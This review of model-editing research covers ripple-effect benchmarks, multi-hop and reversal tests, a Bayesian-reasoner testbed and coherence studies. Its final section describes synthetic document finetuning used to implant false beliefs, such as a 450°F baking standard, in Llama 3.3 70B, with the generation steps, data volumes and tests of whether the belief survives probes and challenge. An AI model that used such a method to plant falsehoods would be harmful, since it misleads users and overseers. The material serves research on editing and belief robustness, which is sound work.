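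| | Which RippleEdits questions | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Must change | Subject aliasing; both kinds of compositionality, if the other fact in the chain is independent of the edit; logical generalisation from rules without exceptions | The new answer follows with certainty |
| Must stay | Preservation, if the relation allows several objects; relation specificity, if the model treats the two facts as independent | The edit is no evidence either way |
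| Undetermined by the edit | Logical generalisation from rules with exceptions; compositionality, if the edit casts doubt on the other fact; relation specificity, if one fact is evidence about the other | The answer depends on the model's other beliefs |

Siblinghood falls into two of these groups. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is certainly Carminowe's sibling. Two children of the same mother are also certainly siblings, if half-siblings count. But the reverse rule, that siblings have the same mother, has exceptions, and Cohen and colleagues use it as if it had none. Under that rule, Carminowe's mother would also be Prince's mother. Yet in Cohen and colleagues' example of relation specificity, Prince's mother should stay the same.

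Neither label is right in general. Suppose a model believes that 85% of siblings share a mother, and an edit raises the probability that the two men are siblings to 0.95. The probability that they share a mother should then be about 0.85 × 0.95, or 0.81. If they do share a mother, the model was wrong about at least one man's mother. It should mostly revise whichever belief it held less firmly, and the edit doesn't indicate which one that is.

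Compositionality has a similar gap. One of the false edits makes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina the wife of Bill Gates. A question of the first kind would then ask for a fact about Gates's wife, such as her date of birth, and the expected answer comes from Malaspina's Wikidata entry. Using that answer assumes that the edit is no evidence about her. But she was a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman, so anyone who came to believe in this marriage would doubt the date or suspect that two women had the same name.

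The hand-made lists can't represent a consequence that is only probable. Each relation either has a rule that gives one new answer or must keep its old answer. For example, a person's school doesn't always determine their occupation, so occupation would presumably stay off the list for Arthur Green's schooling. A model that correctly became more confident that he is an architect could then score lower on relation specificity. Adding occupation to the list wouldn't help, because a rule would then require "architect" as the answer for everyone who attended the school.

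Filtering the questions doesn't solve this. It checks whether a model knows the individual facts, but not how strongly the model connects them.

The scoring also counts abstentions as errors. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA. In 20.5% of them the model still gave the old answer, in 34.5% it gave a wrong or unrelated one, and in 45% it abstained with a phrase such as "unknown". The 45% figure doesn't separate abstentions that could be reasonable, such as one about Prince's mother after an edit to his siblings, from those that could not, such as one about who Carminowe's sibling is.

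### Longer chains of reasoning

MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) tests whether a model can use an edited fact as one step in a longer argument. For example, after the edit that moves Messi to Inter Miami, a question might ask for the capital of the country where his club plays. The answer should change from Paris to Washington. A model fails if it gives any other answer, even if it names the new club correctly when asked directly.

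Questions that combine the edited fact with several others extend the compositionality tests. The expected answer is certain if the other facts are, so most of these answers must change after the edit. But a wrong answer doesn't show the cause of the failure. The model may not have learned the edited fact, may have lost one of the other facts, or may be unable to combine several facts in one go.

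*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests for the opposite failure, in which the old fact can still be inferred from the model's other beliefs. Suppose an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The model may name Ilvermorny as his school but still say that Harry belongs to Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts. The last two answers together imply that he attends Hogwarts.

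To find such routes, Baser and colleagues ask the unedited model questions, have it reason step by step, and extract the facts it mentions. People then remove errors and add missing facts. The result is a graph of the model's associations, which the researchers use to make chains of up to five questions. Each question covers a single link, whereas MQuAKE puts all the steps into one question. Their test set, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains.

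Their score, *indirect fact recovery*, compares the strength of each chain before and after the edit. The strength R of a chain is the product of the probabilities that the model gives the original answer at each step. For chains of length n,

recovery = Σ (R′/R)/√n ÷ Σ 1/√n,

where both sums run over all chains that worked before the edit. Short chains count for more. If a one-step chain keeps 20% of its strength and a two-step chain keeps 80%, the score is (0.20 + 0.80/√2)/(1 + 1/√2), or about 0.45. A high score means that the old fact is still easy to deduce, which counts as failure.

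With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, the direct edit to Harry's school succeeded, but 80 of 100 chains still led to Hogwarts, and the recovery score was 0.78. A separate preservation score measures how well the model keeps facts about subjects other than the edited one. Across the whole test set, the same model gave these results:

| Method | Direct edit succeeded | Recovery of the old fact (lower is better) | Preservation (higher is better) |
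|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

General damage probably explains much of ROME's low recovery score. If every link in a five-step chain kept only 68.5% of its probability, the whole chain would keep 15% of its strength, even if the edit affected Harry's connections with Hogwarts no more than any others. Baser and colleagues also warn that over-editing can cause low recovery, so they report both scores.

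Modularity is more specific about which links should break. If an edit says that Harry went to Ilvermorny, the model should give up the belief that he belongs to Gryffindor, because a student at Ilvermorny is very unlikely to belong to it. The model should keep its belief about which school Gryffindor belongs to, because where Harry went to school has no bearing on that. Losing either belief would break the chain and lower the recovery score equally, but only losing the belief about Gryffindor's school would lower the preservation score.

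Requiring every chain to break can be too strict. Baser and colleagues keep a chain if it *plausibly* implies the original fact, and a plausible argument can have true premises and a false conclusion. Suppose one chain says that Harry's best friend studied at Hogwarts and that best friends usually meet at school. Someone who learns that Harry went to Ilvermorny should keep both beliefs and conclude that this friendship is an exception. Under modularity, such chains no longer support the original fact because the model now has direct information about Harry, and their links can stay unchanged. Which beliefs should change also depends on how the edit is interpreted. If it means that Harry transferred to Ilvermorny, he may well have been in Gryffindor first.

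### Reverse questions

A model that learns "A's husband is B" often can't answer who B's wife is. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. It also occurs with edits, and the usual remedy is to make a separate edit in each direction.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* that the problem comes from how a model stores relations. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained small models from scratch on sentences about who was whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For half of the families, they left out every statement about fathers and mothers. A model could still infer these from the remaining relations if it had learned from the other families how the relations are connected.

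One experiment compared 27 models trained with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All of them learned the training sentences perfectly. The models with little weight decay failed on facts missing from those sentences. With more weight decay, some models still failed, but others were nearly always right.

The successful models had a *bilinear* structure in their middle layers. For a subject with hidden-state vector s and an object with vector o, a matrix M for each relation gives the score

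sᵀMo,

which is close to 1 if the fact is true and close to 0 if it is false. Since sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs, transposing the matrix for "husband" gives one for "wife". Multiplying two matrices combines their relations, so those for "husband" and "mother" together give an approximate matrix for "father". In the successful models, these matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time at their best layer.

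Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one layer at a time to give a woman a different husband, making 50 edits per model. Nearly all the direct edits succeeded in both kinds of model. But only the models with the bilinear structure also updated who the husband's wife was, who the children's father was and who the new husband's children were. These models also left more unrelated facts unchanged. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear matrices accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over to related facts (R² = 0.939).

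This is good evidence that how a model stores a relation affects what an edit can do, whatever the editing method. But the evidence is correlational, and it comes from models with about 206 million parameters trained on tidy synthetic data. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models store relations this way.

The tidy data also make some consequences more certain than they are in real life. In these families, a mother's husband is always the father of her children, so a model trained on them should change the father when the husband changes. For real people, it depends on the reason for the edit. If an edit changes Ann's husband to Carl to correct a wrong name, Carl is probably also her children's father, but if Ann has remarried, their father stays the same. In both cases, the model must also update Carl's wife to Ann.

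Even a simple reverse question can have several right answers. If an edit adds Messi to the players at Inter Miami, the other correct answers to "Who plays for Inter Miami?" should stay in place. A test that requires his name would penalise a model that correctly names a teammate.

### Edits within a hierarchy

Nested categories also make some consequences of an edit certain. If an edit moves Paris from France to Japan, it should also move Paris from Europe to Asia. If it moves Paris to Germany, Paris should stay in Europe.

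In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of consistency in four models, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They estimated a direction in the model's hidden states for each category, such as "part of France". To edit a fact, they left the weights unchanged and, while the model processed the name, subtracted the direction for the old category and added the one for the new.

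On Llama 3.1 8B, this made the new category more probable than the old one 56% of the time. When Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct category, predictions about higher categories sometimes changed or stayed the same, as the hierarchy required, but this varied between subjects and models. The levels don't always agree even before an edit. When they used their directions to read off the location of Leping, a Chinese city, they got India as its country but Eastern Asia as its region.

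A fact's position in the hierarchy also seems to affect how far an edit spreads. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to arrange facts from economics, physics, history and biology into three levels: broad root concepts, intermediate topics and specific leaf items. They edited facts at each level with AlphaEdit and used multiple-choice questions to check the edited fact, its reverse, chains of related facts and knowledge that should stay the same. They tested 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters.

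Edits tended to alter related facts unintentionally, and this was worse near the root than at the leaves. The effects of unlearning, by contrast, mostly failed to spread beyond the target. Luo and colleagues also found that edits to higher or more central concepts were harder to carry out fully.

Some of this asymmetry is to be expected. More facts depend on a broad concept than on a specific item, so an edit near the root should change more answers. Whether a change counts as spreading too far depends on which answers Luo and colleagues decided should stay the same. For example, an edit to a broad economic principle could reasonably make many specific claims a little less probable without making any of them false. A multiple-choice question detects this only if the model's preferred answer changes, and the change counts as damage if that answer was supposed to stay the same.

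### Editing a neighbourhood of facts together

If a single edit doesn't produce its required consequences, an editor can list them and edit them too. But each additional edit can also disturb facts that should stay. Huang and colleagues measured both effects for five earlier methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should change but lost 64.7% of the facts that should stay. AlphaEdit lost the most, 71.2%, although it was second best at updating.

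Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, plans all the changes before touching the weights. It starts from the requested edit, a list of related facts that should change with it, and a list of facts to preserve. It then chooses a new value vector vᵢ for each fact to be changed by minimising the sum of three terms:

- Σ −log P(oᵢ\*|vᵢ), which is small when each new value makes the desired answer oᵢ\* probable.
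- α Σ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖², which penalises moving a value far from the current one, Wkᵢ. The penalty is larger if the fact's key kᵢ points in a similar direction to the key of some preserved fact, which dᵢ measures.
- β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖², which penalises giving very different values to two facts with similar keys. The weight sᵢⱼ is larger the closer the two keys are.

The constants α and β set how much the penalties count. The last term is there because one matrix has to produce all the values. If two keys are almost the same, only a large change to the matrix can map them to very different values.

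Before editing, the method checks whether the planned values produce the desired answers. It rejects the request if the main edit or more than one of the related facts fails. Otherwise, it applies the values with AlphaEdit's update. On Llama 3, about 96% of requests passed.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 839 popular edits from RippleEdits, applied in batches of ten. They counted all requests, including rejected ones, which avoids the selection problem in the earlier scores. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B:

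| | AlphaEdit | Best earlier method on each measure | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested edit succeeds | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.2 |
| Logical generalisation | 60.5 | 63.1 | 72.1 |
| Compositionality, both kinds | 43.2 | 49.3 | 58.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 62.6 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 55.7 | 58.7 | 72.4 |
| Preservation | 41.4 | 49.7 | 63.8 |

Across the three models tested, each ripple score was at least 7% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier method's, while the success rate of the requested edits fell by about 3%. Removing the penalty for moving values near preserved keys lowered relation specificity from 72.4% to 56.1% and preservation from 63.8% to 44.6%. Removing the penalty for separating similar facts lowered each of the three measures of required change by about 11 points.

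Rejecting bad plans helped more than one might expect. Without the check, the method attempted every edit, but logical generalisation fell from 72.1% to 66.4%. Only about 31 of the 839 requests had failed the check, and a rejected edit rarely produces the right consequences by itself. Applying those few edits probably also damaged the results of other edits.

AlphaEdit's 60.5% for logical generalisation isn't comparable with the 21.0% in *SUIT*. Huang and colleagues gave every method the lists of related facts and had the older methods edit those facts as well. Their scores therefore measure how well a method makes a set of listed changes, and are little evidence of whether editing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it.

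The lists seem fairly reliable. Huang and colleagues checked 200 sampled requests from RippleEdits and judged 92.5% of the neighbourhoods free of errors and conflicts. But each fact has to be on one list or the other, and the first term in the objective keeps falling until the desired answer has a probability of 1. If someone listed "Arthur is an architect" as a consequence of where he studied, the method would push its probability towards 1, higher than the model's own beliefs support.

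## Edited models compared with a Bayesian reasoner

To test whether an edited model assigns the right probability to an uncertain consequence, a tester needs to know what that probability should be. Nobody knows this for most facts about the real world, so Hase and colleagues invented a world in which they could calculate it. They trained a small language model on sentences about that world, edited the model, and compared its probabilities with those of a Bayesian reasoner that had the same sentences as evidence.

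### A world with known dependencies

The names and properties come from Wikidata. Hase and colleagues took ten relations that often occur together and arranged them in five pairs, so that an upstream fact affects a downstream one:

| Upstream fact | Downstream fact |
|---|---|
| Place of education | Occupation |
| Place of birth | Citizenship |
| Playing position | Sports team |
| Sport | Time zone |
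| Type of thing | Country |

The pairs of relations were chosen by how often they co-occur, and some make little sense as cause and effect. For example, playing a particular sport doesn't determine someone's time zone. But in the invented world the downstream fact does depend on the upstream one, because the program that generated the sentences used the upstream fact to choose it.

For each fact, the program wrote ten sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". At least six name the same object, which counts as the true one, and the rest may name others. About 20% of the facts have a known upstream fact. For these, the program drew the object from the distribution Wikidata records for everything with that upstream property, so everyone who went to a given school has the same most common occupation in the text. A model can learn the other 80% only by memorising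 them.

The corpus also contains a million sentences that label a claim true or false, and 400,000 that use "and", "or" or "not". It has 204 million tokens about 47,000 subjects. The language model, a scaled-down version of Mistral 7B, has 83 million parameters. After five passes through the corpus, it gave the correct answer for more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

### How the reasoner calculates its answers

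The Bayesian reasoner works by counting sentences. It starts with one imaginary sentence for each possible object, so that nothing has probability zero, and adds the real ones:

P(o|s, r) = (1 + number of sentences "s r o") / (the same quantity summed over all objects).

Suppose there are five possible schools, and of the ten sentences about Arthur's education, eight name the architecture school and two name a law school. The architecture school gets a probability of 9/15, or 0.60, the law school gets 0.20, and each of the other three gets 0.067.

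The probability of a downstream fact is a sum over the possible upstream facts:

P(occupation|Arthur) = Σ P(occupation|school) × P(school|Arthur).

This is the *law of total probability*, the equation behind Arthur's earlier tables, with more than two cases. The first factor comes from counting the occupations of everyone who attended each school. Since sentences about the same person can name different schools, the counts are fractional. If 80% of the sentences about someone's education name Harvard and 20% name Yale, 80% of that person's occupation counts go to Harvard and 20% to Yale.

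An edit request enters the calculation as extra copies of one sentence. In the example, one copy of a sentence placing Arthur at a third school would raise that school's probability only from 0.067 to 0.125, while 265 copies would raise it to 0.95. The number of copies, or weight, represents the strength of the evidence behind the request. Hase and colleagues allowed for either 1,000 copies or the smallest number that brings the new fact to 0.95, and all their reported results use the second option. The other schools keep their relative proportions, and the link between school and occupation comes from the whole population. The result is therefore very nearly a Jeffrey revision of Arthur's schooling, the recommended change under modularity for an edit to a plain fact.

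### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases. Half of the requested edits repeated claims already in the corpus, and half contradicted it. They edited the language model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix without changing the original weights. Their method was very similar to ROME because they restricted the addition to rank one and applied it to the same feed-forward matrices that ROME targets. Each edit took 40 steps of gradient descent.

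They then asked four kinds of question. *Accuracy* is how often the model's answer matched the reasoner's most probable one. *Mean error* is the average absolute difference between the model's probability and the reasoner's. The last two columns cover only edits that change the reasoner's answer to the downstream question.

| Question about | Accuracy, all edits | Mean error, all edits | Accuracy, downstream answer should change | Mean error, downstream answer should change |
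|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.23 → 0.05 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Same subject, another relation | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| Another subject, same relation | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| Another subject, another relation | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.34 → 0.34 |

One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. The Bayesian reasoner's most probable occupation for her then changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not update her occupation.

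The edits changed the correct downstream answers, and the model apparently kept giving the old ones, so the fall from 97% to 1% doesn't mean that the edits scrambled its answers. These edits would have scored nearly full marks on a conventional locality test that listed occupation among the facts to preserve.

Under modularity, the model should have kept the relation between university and occupation fixed and let the probability of the occupation change. Instead, it kept the old probability. For Coates, combining the new university with the old occupation implies that this university's students tend to become Hollywood producers. The edits don't seem to have damaged the general relation, since answers about other subjects barely changed, but the model didn't apply it to her.

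Some of the disagreement with the Bayesian reasoner existed before editing. For the edits in the last two columns, the mean error for the downstream fact was 0.34 before editing and 0.59 after, so the edits added 0.25.

The model did much better when an edit corrected a fact it had failed to learn in training. Accuracy on the corrected fact rose from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on the same subject's other relation fell only from 100% to 97%. A model that has memorised someone's occupation separately can have the occupation right and the school wrong, and correcting the school then makes the two consistent. Most tests instead insert falsehoods, which make consistent facts inconsistent.

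### What the labels take for granted

The reasoner calculates the probability of each school from sentences about schooling alone. If an edit makes Arthur an architect, these formulas leave his schooling unchanged, because they treat the edit as a change to his occupation and not as evidence about his past. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a known causal graph. This doesn't affect their main result, which concerns edits to upstream facts. But a model that correctly reasoned backwards from an occupation to a school would score worse against the same labels.

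A second assumption matters more for the 1% figure. The formula for a downstream fact, such as a person's occupation, uses only which school she attended and what its students do, and leaves out what the corpus says about her own occupation. This is right for the invented world, where the program drew every sentence about Coates's occupation from her school's mix, but it would be wrong for most real people. If ten sources call a woman a film producer, they are evidence about her career wherever she studied, and someone who corrects her university should still believe them. The probability that she is a producer is then close to 1 given either university, so under modularity a real model should hardly change it after such an edit.

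The reasoner also predicts sentences, which isn't quite the same as having credences about Arthur. Suppose he attended one of two schools, and each sentence names the right one with probability 0.8. If eight sentences name the first school and two name the second, the evidence favours the first by 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1, and someone who wanted to know where he went would be practically certain it was the first. The counting rule gives the first school 9/12, or 0.75, which is a sensible estimate of the probability that the next sentence will name it. This makes the comparison with a model trained to predict text fair, but it also makes the labels closer to text probabilities than to credences.

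### Logical coherence before and after

The sentences with "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" allow a test that needs no outside reasoner. Hase and colleagues compared pairs of the model's own probabilities that ought to be equal, and measured the average gap between them across all edits:

| Rule | Gap before editing | Gap after editing |
|---|---|---|
| A claim is as probable when the model completes it as when the model labels it true | 0.40 | 0.52 |
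| P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model violated all four rules badly before anyone edited it. It had memorised many of the complex sentences but apparently had not learned what the connectives mean.

The first rule is the most informative about editing. After the edit to Coates's education, the model completed "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university but still did not label the same claim true. Editing widened the gap between the two probabilities by 0.12 because it raised the first without a matching rise in the second. The edit changed the model's response to one prompt, and it is doubtful whether the model's credence changed at all.

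The other rules should be used with more caution. A model that gave 0.5 to every true-or-false question would satisfy the rule for "not". The rules for "and" and "or" hold only if A and B are independent. If each has probability 0.5 and they are always true or false together, the coherent value of P(A and B) is 0.5, but the rule gives 0.25. Independence is a reasonable approximation in these tests because B was a randomly chosen sentence, but the rules would be unsuitable for an edited fact and its consequences.

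### Whether a model has probabilities to preserve

*Modularity* presupposes that the model's credences are coherent before the edit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) requires coherence before a model's outputs can be interpreted as posterior probabilities at all, because comparing a model with an ideal reasoner means little if the model's answers contradict each other. The small model does not meet this requirement.

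*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023) reported an earlier experiment with a more favourable conclusion. Betz and Richardson trained versions of T5, a language model from Google, on carefully designed artificial text, and argued that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally. Hase and colleagues object that the world in that experiment contained only a few entities, related by their order in a sequence, and that the metrics compared a model's new probabilities with its own old ones instead of with an ideal reasoner's. That comparison is an advantage for judging modularity, though, because modularity concerns how a model's credences should change, whatever they were at the start.

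Two studies from 2026 tested much stronger models on the law of total probability. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) split a population in two and kept splitting each part into smaller groups. They asked models for an estimate about each group, averaged the estimates weighted by group size, and compared these averages with each other and with the model's direct estimate for the whole population. Frontier models widely violated the law. The averages were often closer to data from real people than the direct estimates were, which Wolf and colleagues call the *macro fallacy*. The models had relevant knowledge about the small groups but didn't reliably use it when answering about the whole population.

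In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a machine with one of three possible faults. Potash used separate prompts to get each model's probability for each fault, for an outcome given each fault, and for the outcome overall. Potash then measured the gap in log-odds between the overall probability the model gave and the one implied by its other answers. For example, if a model gave 0.60 and its other answers implied 0.54, the gap would be about 0.25.

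GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both averaged 0.26, and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.37. On the simpler problems, all seven models were nearly exact when the records included every probability. On problems where the outcome required several linked claims to be true, some models contradicted themselves even when the records included every probability. The gaps were largest when the records for these problems were verbal, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

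Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate answers that vary with the wording from answers that contradict each other regardless of wording. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over wordings would shrink them, but Gemini's persisted across wordings. Tests of edited models need the same check, because an edit may change a neighbouring probability no more than a rewording would.

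Suppose a model directly gives an outcome a probability of 0.60 while its other answers imply 0.54. An edit can't preserve all of these answers, so it matters which are more trustworthy. The results of Wolf and colleagues favour the other answers over the direct one. In Potash's tests, the better choice depended on the model. On questions with large gaps between the direct and recombined answers, Gemini's recombined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, whereas for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answers had smaller errors on average. For those two models, recalculating a downstream fact from the conditional probabilities, as modularity requires, could make a good answer worse.

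*LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, from researchers at Apple, describes a similar problem with updating. Some ways of obtaining a model's new probabilities gave nearly Bayesian results and others followed a learned shortcut, but the shortcuts often did better on the task. Exact updating does worse when it starts from inaccurate probabilities. Modularity likewise preserves a model's mistakes about how facts are related.

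### Scale and the two channels of confidence

Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might have done better, since theirs lacked even basic logical skills. There is evidence that larger models assign more coherent probabilities. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to about 14 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. They compared, for instance, how much more probable "William Shakespeare" was than "Jane Austen" as someone's favourite author, before and after the text said that the person preferred social observers. Bayes's theorem predicts the size of the shift from how probable the remark is for a fan of each author.

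Predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen model, and across all models the correlation rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But every model shifted less than predicted. For the Qwen model, actual shifts averaged 48% of the predicted ones on the log-odds scale, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplied them by about 2.7. Imran and colleagues put the evidence in the prompt and didn't edit any weights, so the higher correlation in larger models may not carry over to edits.

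Direct tests of edits on larger models give mixed results. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that facts implanted by directly editing weights generalised poorly. But Luo and colleagues found unintended changes to related facts in much larger models, which is the opposite of the small model's inertia.

These studies also differ in what they measure. Hase and colleagues and Imran and colleagues use token probabilities, while Potash and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) ask the model to state a number. The two measures can disagree. Fine-tuning on human ratings encourages models to express doubt in words, or not at all, and has made token probabilities less reliable on some benchmarks. Hase and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which measure reflects a fine-tuned model's credence. Most editing methods act on token probabilities, which may not reflect it.

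Potash's most coherent models also used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. A model can produce coherent numbers by calculating them when asked, even if the associations in its weights are inconsistent. The small model couldn't reason this way because it had to complete each sentence immediately.

### The catalogue of problems

The experiment takes up only the second half of the paper. The first half lists twelve open problems with model editing, and the journal version by Hase and colleagues lists thirteen. These are the twelve:

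| Problem | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| *Defining the task* | |
| Background beliefs | The right response depends on what the model already believed |
| Many possible worlds | A new fact can be true in several ways |
| Complete corrigibility | Nobody can list the consequences of some edits, such as a moon made of cheese |
| Missing context | A request comes without a source, evidence or a conversation |
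| Coherence at all cost | Working out consequences uses computation that may be better spent elsewhere |
| *Building tests* | |
| Labelling consequences | Even experts disagree about how probable one fact makes another |
| Vague claims | "Half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" has no agreed meaning |
| Correcting errors | The errors left in capable models are on questions that are hard to label |
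| *Assuming editable beliefs* | |
| Agent or simulator | A model may express the beliefs of many authors and have none of its own |
| Agent or database | A model may store text without any tendency towards consistency |
| No learned way to revise | Predicting fixed text doesn't teach a model to change its mind |
| Editing credences | Confidence appears both in token probabilities and in words |

*Background beliefs* are the easiest of these to reconcile with modularity, because under modularity each model starts from its own. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to support the claim about ravens, which sounds absurd. If only one object in the world remains unseen and all the ravens so far were black, finding that the object is a green apple proves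 that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence. Two people who disagree about how many objects there are can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

The same problem affects the experiment. If the language model had learned that 30% of a university's students become politicians, while the reasoner's count gives 70%, a faultless modular revision after an edit to 95% would still miss the reasoner's answer by about 0.38. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found a similar problem with biased coins: models broadly followed Bayes's rule as evidence accumulated in the prompt, and their deviations came mainly from poor starting beliefs. Measuring the small model's conditional probabilities before each edit would have shown how much of its error also came from its starting beliefs.

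The problem of *many possible worlds* is harder. Suppose a trustworthy source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American or both Canadian, and Hase and colleagues find it unclear what a model should then say about Obama's nationality. They turn to the philosopher David Lewis's idea of asking which possible world is most similar to ours, but this often gives no clear answer. Instead of a similarity ranking, a Bayesian needs credences in things she considers nearly impossible. Suppose she gives 0.01 to Obama being Canadian and 0.005 to Trudeau being American, and treats the two as independent. On learning that they are compatriots, she should think they are about twice as likely to be both Canadian as both American. If her credence in an American Trudeau had been 0.02, she should think they are about twice as likely to be both American. This difference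 of 1.5 percentage points is as large as the average inconsistency in the most coherent model that Potash tested, so although modularity gives a definite answer for surprising edits, nobody can measure it reliably.

The weight on each request partly supplies the *missing context*, because it sets how much evidence to assume. It doesn't show who made the request, which should sometimes decide whether a model accepts it. Hase and colleagues point out that developers want a model to accept their corrections but resist both false claims from users and fine-tuning that removes its safeguards. Editing benchmarks treat acceptance as success in every case.

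The doubts about whether language models are more like agents, simulators or databases are more fundamental, because they concern whether any standard of rational revision applies. A model that imitates many authors may have no single set of beliefs to edit, and an edit may fail to carry over to a different prompt because the model then imitates a different author. If a model is more like a database, nobody should expect it to infer the consequences of an edit, so its maintainers have to enter each one. Fine-tuning for truthful, consistent answers pushes a model towards one set of beliefs, but Hase and colleagues don't know how far. They also mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which would be a rudimentary ability to weigh evidence.

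When an edit doesn't carry over to related facts, the fault may lie with the editing method, with the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or with the assumption that it has beliefs. The invented corpus removes one complication because it has no authors with different opinions. But the small model was trained only to predict text, which by the paper's own argument makes it a weak candidate for having beliefs. Its failure is good evidence that a rank-one edit doesn't produce the edited fact's probable consequences on its own, though a model trained for consistency might behave differently.

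In 2023, Pinter and Elhadad argued in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* that editing can't be a systematic remedy for factual errors, and recommended better-defined alternatives instead, such as keeping facts in documents that a model looks up. Hase and colleagues reply that developers will still need control over what a model itself believes, and that a formal testbed at least lets researchers measure exactly how far an edited model falls short. An explicit reasoner can also be used to train language models. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* does this with a Bayesian assistant that reached 81% accuracy at recommending options to users, better than people or off-the-shelf models.

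The reply works for the invented world, where the causal graph, the evidence and the weight of each edit are fixed in advance. But even there, the target probabilities depend on choices that Hase and colleagues say others could make differently. For example, their reasoner learns about each university separately. A reasoner that expected Harvard and Yale graduates to have similar careers would use evidence about one group to update its beliefs about the other, and would give different target probabilities for the same edit.

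## Changing a belief with documents or with a statement in the prompt

In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, the Bayesian reasoner learned each edit from extra sentences, while the language model received a small, direct change to its weights. Researchers can also use text to change a language model's belief. In *synthetic document finetuning*, they train the model on thousands of generated documents that treat the new fact as true. In a *prompt edit*, they state the fact in the text that the model reads before a question, without changing its weights.

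### From a fact to a set of documents

*Believe It or Not* used document training to implant false claims, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, think of ideas for each kind, write the documents and then revise them.
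3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict all of this text except the tags.

The main runs used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to implant one claim in Llama 3.3 70B. Generating them cost about $80 per claim. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the least plausible claims.

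### How deeply a model believes an implanted claim

The study defines *belief depth* as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. It has three parts:

- *Use in distant tasks.* The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- *Resistance to challenge.* They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
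- *Internal representation.* They trained a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that separates true from false statements using the model's hidden states, and applied it to the implanted claim.

The researchers tested 24 false claims in four groups: claims about events after the model's training data ended, claims about earlier events, subtle technical errors, and egregious falsehoods such as an inverse cube law of gravity. They compared document training with AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly, and with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts written by Claude. For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the universe context into a separate edit.

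| | Prompt | AlphaEdit | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in distant tasks | Yes, for most claims | Mostly no | Yes, for most claims |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | Often no | No | Yes, except for some egregious claims |
| An ordinary truth probe reads the claim as true | Yes, except for the most egregious | Mostly no | Yes, except for the most egregious |
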